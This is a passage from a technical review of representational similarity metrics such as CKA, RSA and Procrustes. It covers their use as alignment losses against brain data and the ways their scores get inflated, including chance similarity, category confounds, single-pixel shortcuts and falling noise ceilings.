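The study is weaker evidence about alignment losses than the headline figure suggests, because each simulated choice carried little information and a lot of noise, while a loss that compares two artificial networks can use the exact activity of every unit. Avitan and Golan describe an earlier noise-free test by Yena Han, Tomaso Poggio and Brian Cheung. When the true architecture was among the candidates, CKA always ranked it first, and cross-validated linear regression identified most architectures but not all.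 When the true architecture was missing, regression was somewhat less likely than CKA to choose a model from the wrong family. The second case is usually the relevant one for alignment losses, because the trained network rarely has the same architecture as its reference, and never does when the reference is a brain.

### Matching a brain as well as another brain does

Höfling and colleagues' comparison of 47 vision models with brain scans shows how a permissive metric can leave little room for better models to score higher. They divided each model's score by the average score between pairs of people, so 1 means that the model resembles a person's brain area as much as another person's brain does. With linear predictivity, the best model scored at least 1 in 13 of the 19 visual areas and between 0.79 and 0.97 in the other six. With RSA, the highest score in any area was 0.86.

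A model can score above 1 without predicting the brain well. In the primary visual cortex, one model scored 1.10 while explaining only 17 percent of the variance. A score of 1 is a fairly low bar because another person's scan is a noisy predictor, while a model's features contain no measurement noise. Höfling and colleagues suggest that the average of the other nine people's scans may be a more meaningful target. It is less noisy and sets a substantially higher standard.

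RSA is stricter, and its scores left room for improvement, but it didn't separate the leading models well either. Höfling and colleagues counted a model as tied with the best if its average score fell within the 95 percent confidence interval of the best model's average. Most areas had several tied models, which differed in architecture, training data and objective, so the scores didn't show which model was most like the brain.

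To address this, they compared each area with all the others. An area's alignment pattern is the list of its similarities to the 19 areas in another person's brain. They correlated this pattern with a model layer's similarities to the same 19 areas.

A smaller example shows how this can break a tie. Suppose a brain area has a similarity of 0.9 to the same area in another person's brain, and 0.6 and 0.3 to two other areas there. Model A's similarities to those three areas are 0.5, 0.35 and 0.2, and model B's are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. The models are tied on the first area, with 0.5 each. But A's pattern of similarities has a correlation of 1 with the brain area's pattern, while B's has a correlation of only 0.5, because B resembles the second area more than the one it is supposed to model.

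RSA patterns correlated between people at 0.91 in the primary visual cortex and at least 0.68 in every other area. In six areas, the patterns also matched the density of nerve fibers between areas better than chance. The fiber densities came from separate scans of 1,065 people. Requiring models to do well on both the score and the pattern sharply reduced the number of candidates for most areas. This requirement ruled out most matches for V-JEPA 2, a family of video models that had the highest overall scores on both metrics. With linear predictivity, these models predicted the primary visual cortex and higher areas about equally well, although the areas do different things.

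One can compute alignment patterns with any metric, so the extra discrimination didn't come from a smaller invariance class. A designer who finds a strict metric too restrictive could therefore try to constrain the network by comparing it with several areas or layers.

### Differences that show in behavior

A metric can be good at telling networks apart and still pick out differences that hardly affect what the networks do. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, using 20 image datasets and 19 vision models, some trained and some with random weights. Seventeen of the datasets contained familiar objects in altered forms, such as sketches and silhouettes, and three required new skills, such as recognizing faces or species of flower.

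For each dataset, the researchers trained a linear classifier on each model's activity and compared the models' answers, including which categories they confused and which images they got wrong. They made a table of the behavioral similarity between every pair of models, then correlated it with each metric's table of representational similarity.

| Metric | Average correlation with behavior |
|---|---|
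| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| Canonical correlation analysis | 0.22 |

The low values for the last two metrics support the case against permissive metrics, but the results for soft matching, the strictest metric in the comparison, complicate it. Soft matching separated convolutional networks from transformers best, with a d′ of 1.61, but it wasn't among the three metrics that tracked behavior most closely. The two kinds of network behaved much alike, and even the behavioral measure that separated them best had a d′ of only 0.61.

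Procrustes separated trained models from untrained ones better than linear predictivity did, with a d′ of 3.73 compared with 0.55. Trained and untrained models also behave very differently, so this one easy distinction may account for much of Procrustes's high correlation with behavior. Bo and colleagues say they didn't fully explore finer differences, such as small changes in architecture or starting weights. Those differences may matter more for an alignment loss, which has to keep working after the network being trained has become competent.

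Linear predictivity did surprisingly badly, given that the behavior came from linear classifiers. In principle, a linear classifier can undo any invertible linear map, just as linear predictivity does. Bo and colleagues attribute the result to regression's ability to map a complex representation to a simpler one without losing accuracy, which lets trained networks predict the activity of untrained ones well. The classifiers may also have been less flexible in practice. With limited training data, a classifier tends to rely on directions with large activity, while linear predictivity ignores how large the activity is along each direction in the predicting network.

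RSA's advantage over regression may not hold for all networks. *Contravariance Theory* shows that activity irrelevant to the task can dominate a raw RSA comparison, making two networks that compute the same function look arbitrarily different. Without that activity, RSA scores rise and fall with ridge regression scores. Some of RSA's power to separate model families could therefore come from features the models don't use. An alignment loss based on raw RSA would train a network to copy those features.

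The *ReSi* benchmark includes finer tests of behavior, which use ten networks that differ only in their random seeds and check whether pairs with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy or in their individual answers. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) reports the best results so far on these tests for both language and vision models, using modified versions of CKA and of distance correlation, a related metric that compares tables of distances.

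One modification treats the table of similarities as the probabilities of stepping from one stimulus to another, then compares where a random walk ends up after several steps, which takes into account stimuli that are linked only through others. Another combines the tables from several layers, so it compares whole networks instead of single layers. Khandait and Gerken improved the match with behavior this way, but the metrics are still insensitive to rotation because they start from the same stimulus-by-stimulus tables as the originals.

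Agreement with behavior is an imperfect standard for judging a metric. *ReSi* points out that networks may give different answers because of their final classifiers rather than their representations. Bo and colleagues note that large networks can produce similar answers in different ways, so a metric shouldn't track behavior exactly. If it did, it would give the same score to a network that shares the reference's internal structure and one that only gives the same answers. Using it as an alignment loss would then add nothing to training on the reference's outputs.

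## Ways to raise a score that no choice of invariance prevents

If two networks respond identically to a set of stimuli for different reasons, even the strictest metric gives them a perfect score. Some ways of raising a score therefore depend on which stimuli the designer uses and how many, rather than on which transformations the metric ignores.

### Too few stimuli for a linear map

Suppose a trained network has two units whose centered responses to three photographs are (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1). One of the reference's units responds with (4, 1, −5). Multiplying the first unit by 4.5 and subtracting half of the second gives (4, 1, −5), so R² is 1. But a weighted sum of the two units can match any three responses that average zero, so this score isn't evidence of similarity. If the network's units respond to a fourth photograph with 2 and 0, the same weights predict a response of 9, whatever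 the reference's actual response is.

The example is a small case of the theorem by Kornblith and colleagues about networks with at least as many independent units as stimuli. After centering, one unit fewer is enough, because the response to the last stimulus is determined by the others. With fewer units than that, the score is only partly inflated. Over n stimuli, p random units explain on average p/(n − 1) of the reference's variance. More stimuli would reduce the inflation, but Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional networks have more units in a layer than there are images in their training set.

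An alignment loss computed this way is zero from the start, so it doesn't change the weights. A designer could mistake the low loss for a sign of success.

Cross-validation exposes the problem, as the fourth photograph does in the example. But held-out stimuli usually come from the same collection as the rest, so they test only whether the map generalizes within that collection. Two networks can pass this test while responding alike for different reasons. Held-out accuracy can also be higher for the wrong network, as it often was in Avitan and Golan's simulations.

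### Chance similarity in CKA

CKA doesn't fit a map, so it doesn't reach 1 automatically when stimuli are scarce. But the diagonals of the two Gram matrices can still make it high for unrelated networks. Each diagonal entry is a stimulus's inner product with itself, which is always positive. If P units respond at random with a variance of 1, the diagonal entries are about P, while the others average zero and have a typical size of √P. With 10,000 units, the diagonal entries are about 10,000 and the others are typically about 100 in size, so any two such matrices look alike.

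Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the CKA of random data. For N stimuli and two networks with P units each, it becomes

chance CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1)

The formula assumes that all units are independent and equally active. For real activity, the effective dimensionality D roughly replaces P, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The table shows how the problem grows as the batch shrinks.

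| Stimuli in the batch | Chance CKA, 512 independent units | Chance CKA, effective dimensionality of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| 64 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| 256 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

Batches this small do occur in training. *Rethinking Centered Kernel Alignment in Knowledge Distillation* (2024) tested several batch sizes for a CKA loss and found that 12 worked best.

A network can also exploit this inflation. Suppose the reference has an effective dimensionality of 100 and the batch has 64 stimuli. If the trained network spreads its activity over more directions, raising its own dimensionality from 10 to 100, chance CKA rises from about 0.28 to 0.61. Random noise would be enough to do this. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2026) compared a language model's representations of captions with an image model's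 representations of the matching pictures. Adding random noise to the language model's representations raised ordinary CKA, and so did shuffling the captions, but neither raised the debiased version.

Debiased CKA starts by setting the diagonals of both Gram matrices to zero. It then centers the remaining entries with a formula that allows for the missing ones:

Kᵁᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − rᵢ/(n − 2) − rⱼ/(n − 2) + t/((n − 1)(n − 2)), for i ≠ j

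Here n is the number of stimuli, rᵢ is the sum of row i, and t is the sum of the whole table. The score is the cosine between the two corrected tables. It averages close to zero for unrelated data and can be negative.

The correction can change a study's conclusions. Murphy and colleagues compared two image classifiers with brain scans of people looking at 720 pictures. When they shuffled the scans, pairing each picture with the response to a different one, ordinary CKA fell only slightly. With magnetic recordings of brain activity, it didn't fall at all. Debiased CKA was about zero for the shuffled data and slightly positive for the matched scans. It also showed a pattern that ordinary CKA didn't, in which early visual areas resemble a network's early layers and later areas resemble later ones.

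Murphy and colleagues add that Dapello and colleagues, who trained networks to match monkey recordings, don't say whether their CKA loss was debiased. Chance similarity may therefore have inflated the reported CKA scores, though not the improvements in behavior.

The correction works in small batches too. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) proves that averaging the debiased terms over many batches converges to the value for the whole dataset, and *Objectives Matter* (2023) found no noticeable difference between batches of 32 and 1,024. But a training loss usually takes the ratio within each batch, so its value still varies a lot between small batches. Some recent work already trains on the debiased version, including *Diffusable Latents from Structure-Agnostic Distillation* (2026).

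Debiasing corrects for having few stimuli but not for having few units, which is the usual situation with brain recordings. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased CKA is then too low. If an area has an effective dimensionality of D and the experimenter records Q of its neurons, the score shrinks by a factor of about

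1 / √(1 + (D − 1)/Q)

With D = 100 and Q = 50, the factor is 0.58. A network that matched the whole area perfectly would score 0.58 against the 50 recorded neurons, while a network that copied just those 50 neurons would score 1. A debiased CKA loss would therefore be lower for the copy. Chun and colleagues offer an estimator that corrects for both kinds of sampling. Comparing the network with different neurons from the same area would also reveal the copy.

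### Shuffled baselines

Stricter metrics can also give unrelated data high scores by chance. Gröger and colleagues found that Procrustes scores for such data also rise as the number of units grows relative to the number of stimuli. The inflation can even be larger than for CKA. For random data with as many units as stimuli, CKA averages about 0.5 and NBS, a Procrustes-based score, about 0.75, because the best rotation is fitted to chance resemblances. Soft matching has a similar weakness, since some of the many possible pairs of units will correlate by chance over a small batch.

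Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any metric. They shuffle the stimuli in one representation, recompute the score, and repeat this 200 times. They then find the threshold τ that unrelated data would exceed only about 5 percent of the time, and rescale the original score s:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

A score of 0.90 with a threshold of 0.85 becomes 0.33, while a score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.10 becomes 0.44. The second pair of networks looked much less similar but is further above chance.

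The same method corrects for choosing the best pair of layers. If a researcher compares every layer of one network with every layer of another and reports the highest score, deeper networks have more chances to score well by luck. Gröger and colleagues apply each shuffle to all the layers at once and take the highest score again, so each baseline score is also the highest of the same number of comparisons.

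They used this to recheck a claim that language models become more similar to vision models as they become more capable. Calibration lowered the correlation between a language model's capability ranking and its similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45 with CKA, and from 0.89 to 0.39 with Procrustes. The correlation stayed near 0.85 with a measure of whether the two models agree on each stimulus's nearest neighbors, so some of the convergence appears to be real.

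A shuffled baseline tests only whether two representations are more similar than unrelated ones, so two networks can pass it by a wide margin because their representations share something trivial.

### Categories that every classifier knows

Suppose we show two networks equal numbers of pictures of dogs and cars. Each network has one unit that separates dogs from cars, with a variance of 4, and another that distinguishes individual pictures within each category, with a variance of 1. The first units are perfectly correlated across the two networks, and the second units are uncorrelated. CKA is 4² / (4² + 1²) = 0.94. If we show only dogs, the first unit is constant, centering removes it, and CKA falls to 0.

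CKA exaggerates the agreement because it squares the variances, but NBS and linear predictivity still give 0.80 on the mixed pictures. All three scores mostly reflect the ability to tell dogs from cars, which any competent classifier has.

The 2026 Re-Align Challenge, a competition at a workshop on representational alignment, tested this on real networks. In one track, entrants chose 1,000 images that would make about 141 vision models as dissimilar as possible, measured by the average CKA between pairs of models. Re-Align's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* describes the winning entry, which used only images of dogs and their wild relatives. The team searched 6,250 pictures of 118 dog breeds and seven wild species for the 1,000 that lowered CKA most. The average CKA was about 0.45.

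The team's other entry won the opposite track, where the goal was to find the 20 most similar models. The team had expected vision transformers to win, but the best set consisted mainly of small convolutional networks, with an average CKA of 0.76, according to Re-Align's *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph*. *Dogs aren’t Cars* suggests that small networks lack the capacity to represent anything beyond what the task requires, and that CKA therefore measures shared competence more than shared representation.

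The dog result supports the general point but doesn't measure the size of the effect. The team both restricted the images to dogs and searched for the worst ones, but reported no similar search over mixed categories. Using only dogs also doesn't remove category structure entirely, since ImageNet classifiers learn to tell breeds apart. The explanation for the small networks is untested, because the team didn't check whether those networks still agreed on pictures from a single category.

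The first search for images partly overfitted to the 11 models used to choose them. The predicted score (1 minus the average CKA) was 0.584, but the full set of models gave 0.547. With 25 more varied models, the prediction was 0.559 and the result was 0.554.

An alignment loss computed on batches of varied photographs can reward a network mainly for learning categories, which the task loss already does. Testing on pictures from a single category exposes this, as does shuffling pictures only within their categories. In the example with dogs and cars, shuffling all the pictures together brings debiased CKA close to 0, which makes the original 0.94 look impressive. But the score stays at about 0.94 when dogs are shuffled only among dogs and cars only among cars, which shows that the networks agree on nothing beyond the categories. Gröger and colleagues note that their method needs restricted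 shuffles of this kind when stimuli fall into groups.

Both checks depend on knowing the relevant groups. If the dog pictures differ in brightness, two networks may agree about individual pictures only because both respond to brightness.

### Different features with the same similarities

Two features are confounded if they vary together across the stimuli, as shape and texture do in most photographs of animals. A network that relies on one can then have the same pattern of similarities as a network that relies on the other. In *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) built networks that each relied on a known feature.

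One image classifier was trained on ordinary photographs in ten categories. A second was trained on the same photographs with a single colored pixel added to each, at a position that revealed its category. The second classifier learned to rely on the pixel alone, while the first ignored it. The second classified the altered photographs perfectly but did no better than chance on the originals.

The researchers had placed the added pixels so that categories the first network represented as similar had pixels close together. On the altered photographs, the RSA score between the two networks was almost as high as between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the first network's similarities, or when the researchers tested the networks on photographs without the added pixels.

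Dujmović and colleagues got a similar result with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. A network that relied entirely on a small added patch matched the recordings as well as a network trained on natural images did.

Nobody arranges real images to fit a brain's similarities, so the last experiment used only the ordinary hierarchy of categories. The researchers put the pixels for animate things near each other and away from those for inanimate things, with faces and bodies grouped within the animate set. This was enough for the pixel-based network to match human brain scans as well as a normally trained network did. Random positions gave a significantly lower score. Textures and colors in real photographs plausibly follow the same hierarchy, since cats look more like dogs than like airplanes in many ways.

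Whether this counts as gaming depends on what the designer wants. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that on one philosophical view, a representation is just its pattern of similarities, which would mean the two networks represent the images alike. But a designer who wants a network to recognize objects by shape would not accept one that recognizes them by a pixel.

Ordinary held-out images would not catch the problem because they contain the same pixels, and a shuffled baseline would not catch it because the match between the two tables is real. A stricter metric might reveal that the units have different tuning, but it is not guaranteed to. The remedy is to test on stimuli that separate the features, such as photographs without the pixel or pictures that combine one animal's shape with another's texture.

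This check finds only confounds that someone has thought of. A low score can also mislead, because pictures with unusual combinations of features may produce odd activity even in networks that normally use the same features. Testing on several ordinary datasets is a partial safeguard, because similarity on one doesn't necessarily carry over to another (Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, 2025, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*).

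### A falling noise ceiling

A network can also improve its match to the training sample without improving its match to held-out data, as in the EEG experiment with a CKA loss. Notaro and colleagues measured agreement on held-out data with RSA and also computed a noise ceiling, an estimate of how much agreement is possible given the noise in the data.

Agreement here was the average correlation between two people's tables of dissimilarities, and the ceiling was the average correlation between one person's table and the mean of everyone else's. Averaging cancels some of the noise, so the ceiling is usually higher than the agreement. Researchers often judge an agreement score by how close it comes to the ceiling.

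| Weight of the CKA loss (λ) | Agreement | Noise ceiling | Gap | Agreement ÷ ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.153 | 0.326 | 0.173 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.170 | 0.347 | 0.177 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.118 | 0.256 | 0.138 | 0.46 |
| 30 | 0.135 | 0.252 | 0.116 | 0.54 |

At λ = 30, agreement was lower than without the loss, but the ceiling had fallen further, so the gap between them was a third smaller. As a share of the ceiling, agreement had risen from 47 to 54 percent. A paper that reported only the gap or the percentage could have presented this as better alignment. Across all 12 training runs, the size of the gap had a correlation of 0.89 with the height of the ceiling.

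The results don't show that the loss did harm. Without it, agreement had a standard deviation of 0.085 across three random seeds, almost five times the drop in agreement. The loss raised CKA within training batches by only about 0.04, to roughly 0.54, whether λ was 1 or 30, so this isn't a case where a nearly perfect score proved meaningless.

Reporting agreement and the ceiling separately exposes the false progress. Using a second metric that the loss didn't reward exposes gains specific to the first, but only if the two metrics differ enough. Some versions of RSA are equivalent to CKA, and any metric computed on the same stimuli is open to the same confounds.

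Agreement measured on held-out data with a second metric can still include similarity that the alignment method created. Notaro and colleagues showed this with artificial data from 12 simulated subjects whose true agreement they had set at 0.30. They trained a small network to classify the data, then measured agreement on held-out trials with RSA and got 0.46, which was already too high. When they adjusted each subject's activity so that its variances and correlations matched a common standard, measured agreement rose to 0.84. The ceiling rose from 0.63 to 0.90, so the gap between it and measured agreement shrank from 0.17 to 0.06.

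When Notaro and colleagues gave all the subjects the same underlying structure, so that the true agreement was 1, the same adjustment raised the measured value from 0.69 to 0.95, this time by recovering real similarity. A researcher who saw only the scores would have judged both adjustments a success. Notaro and colleagues could tell them apart because they had generated the data and knew the true agreement, which nobody knows for real brains.
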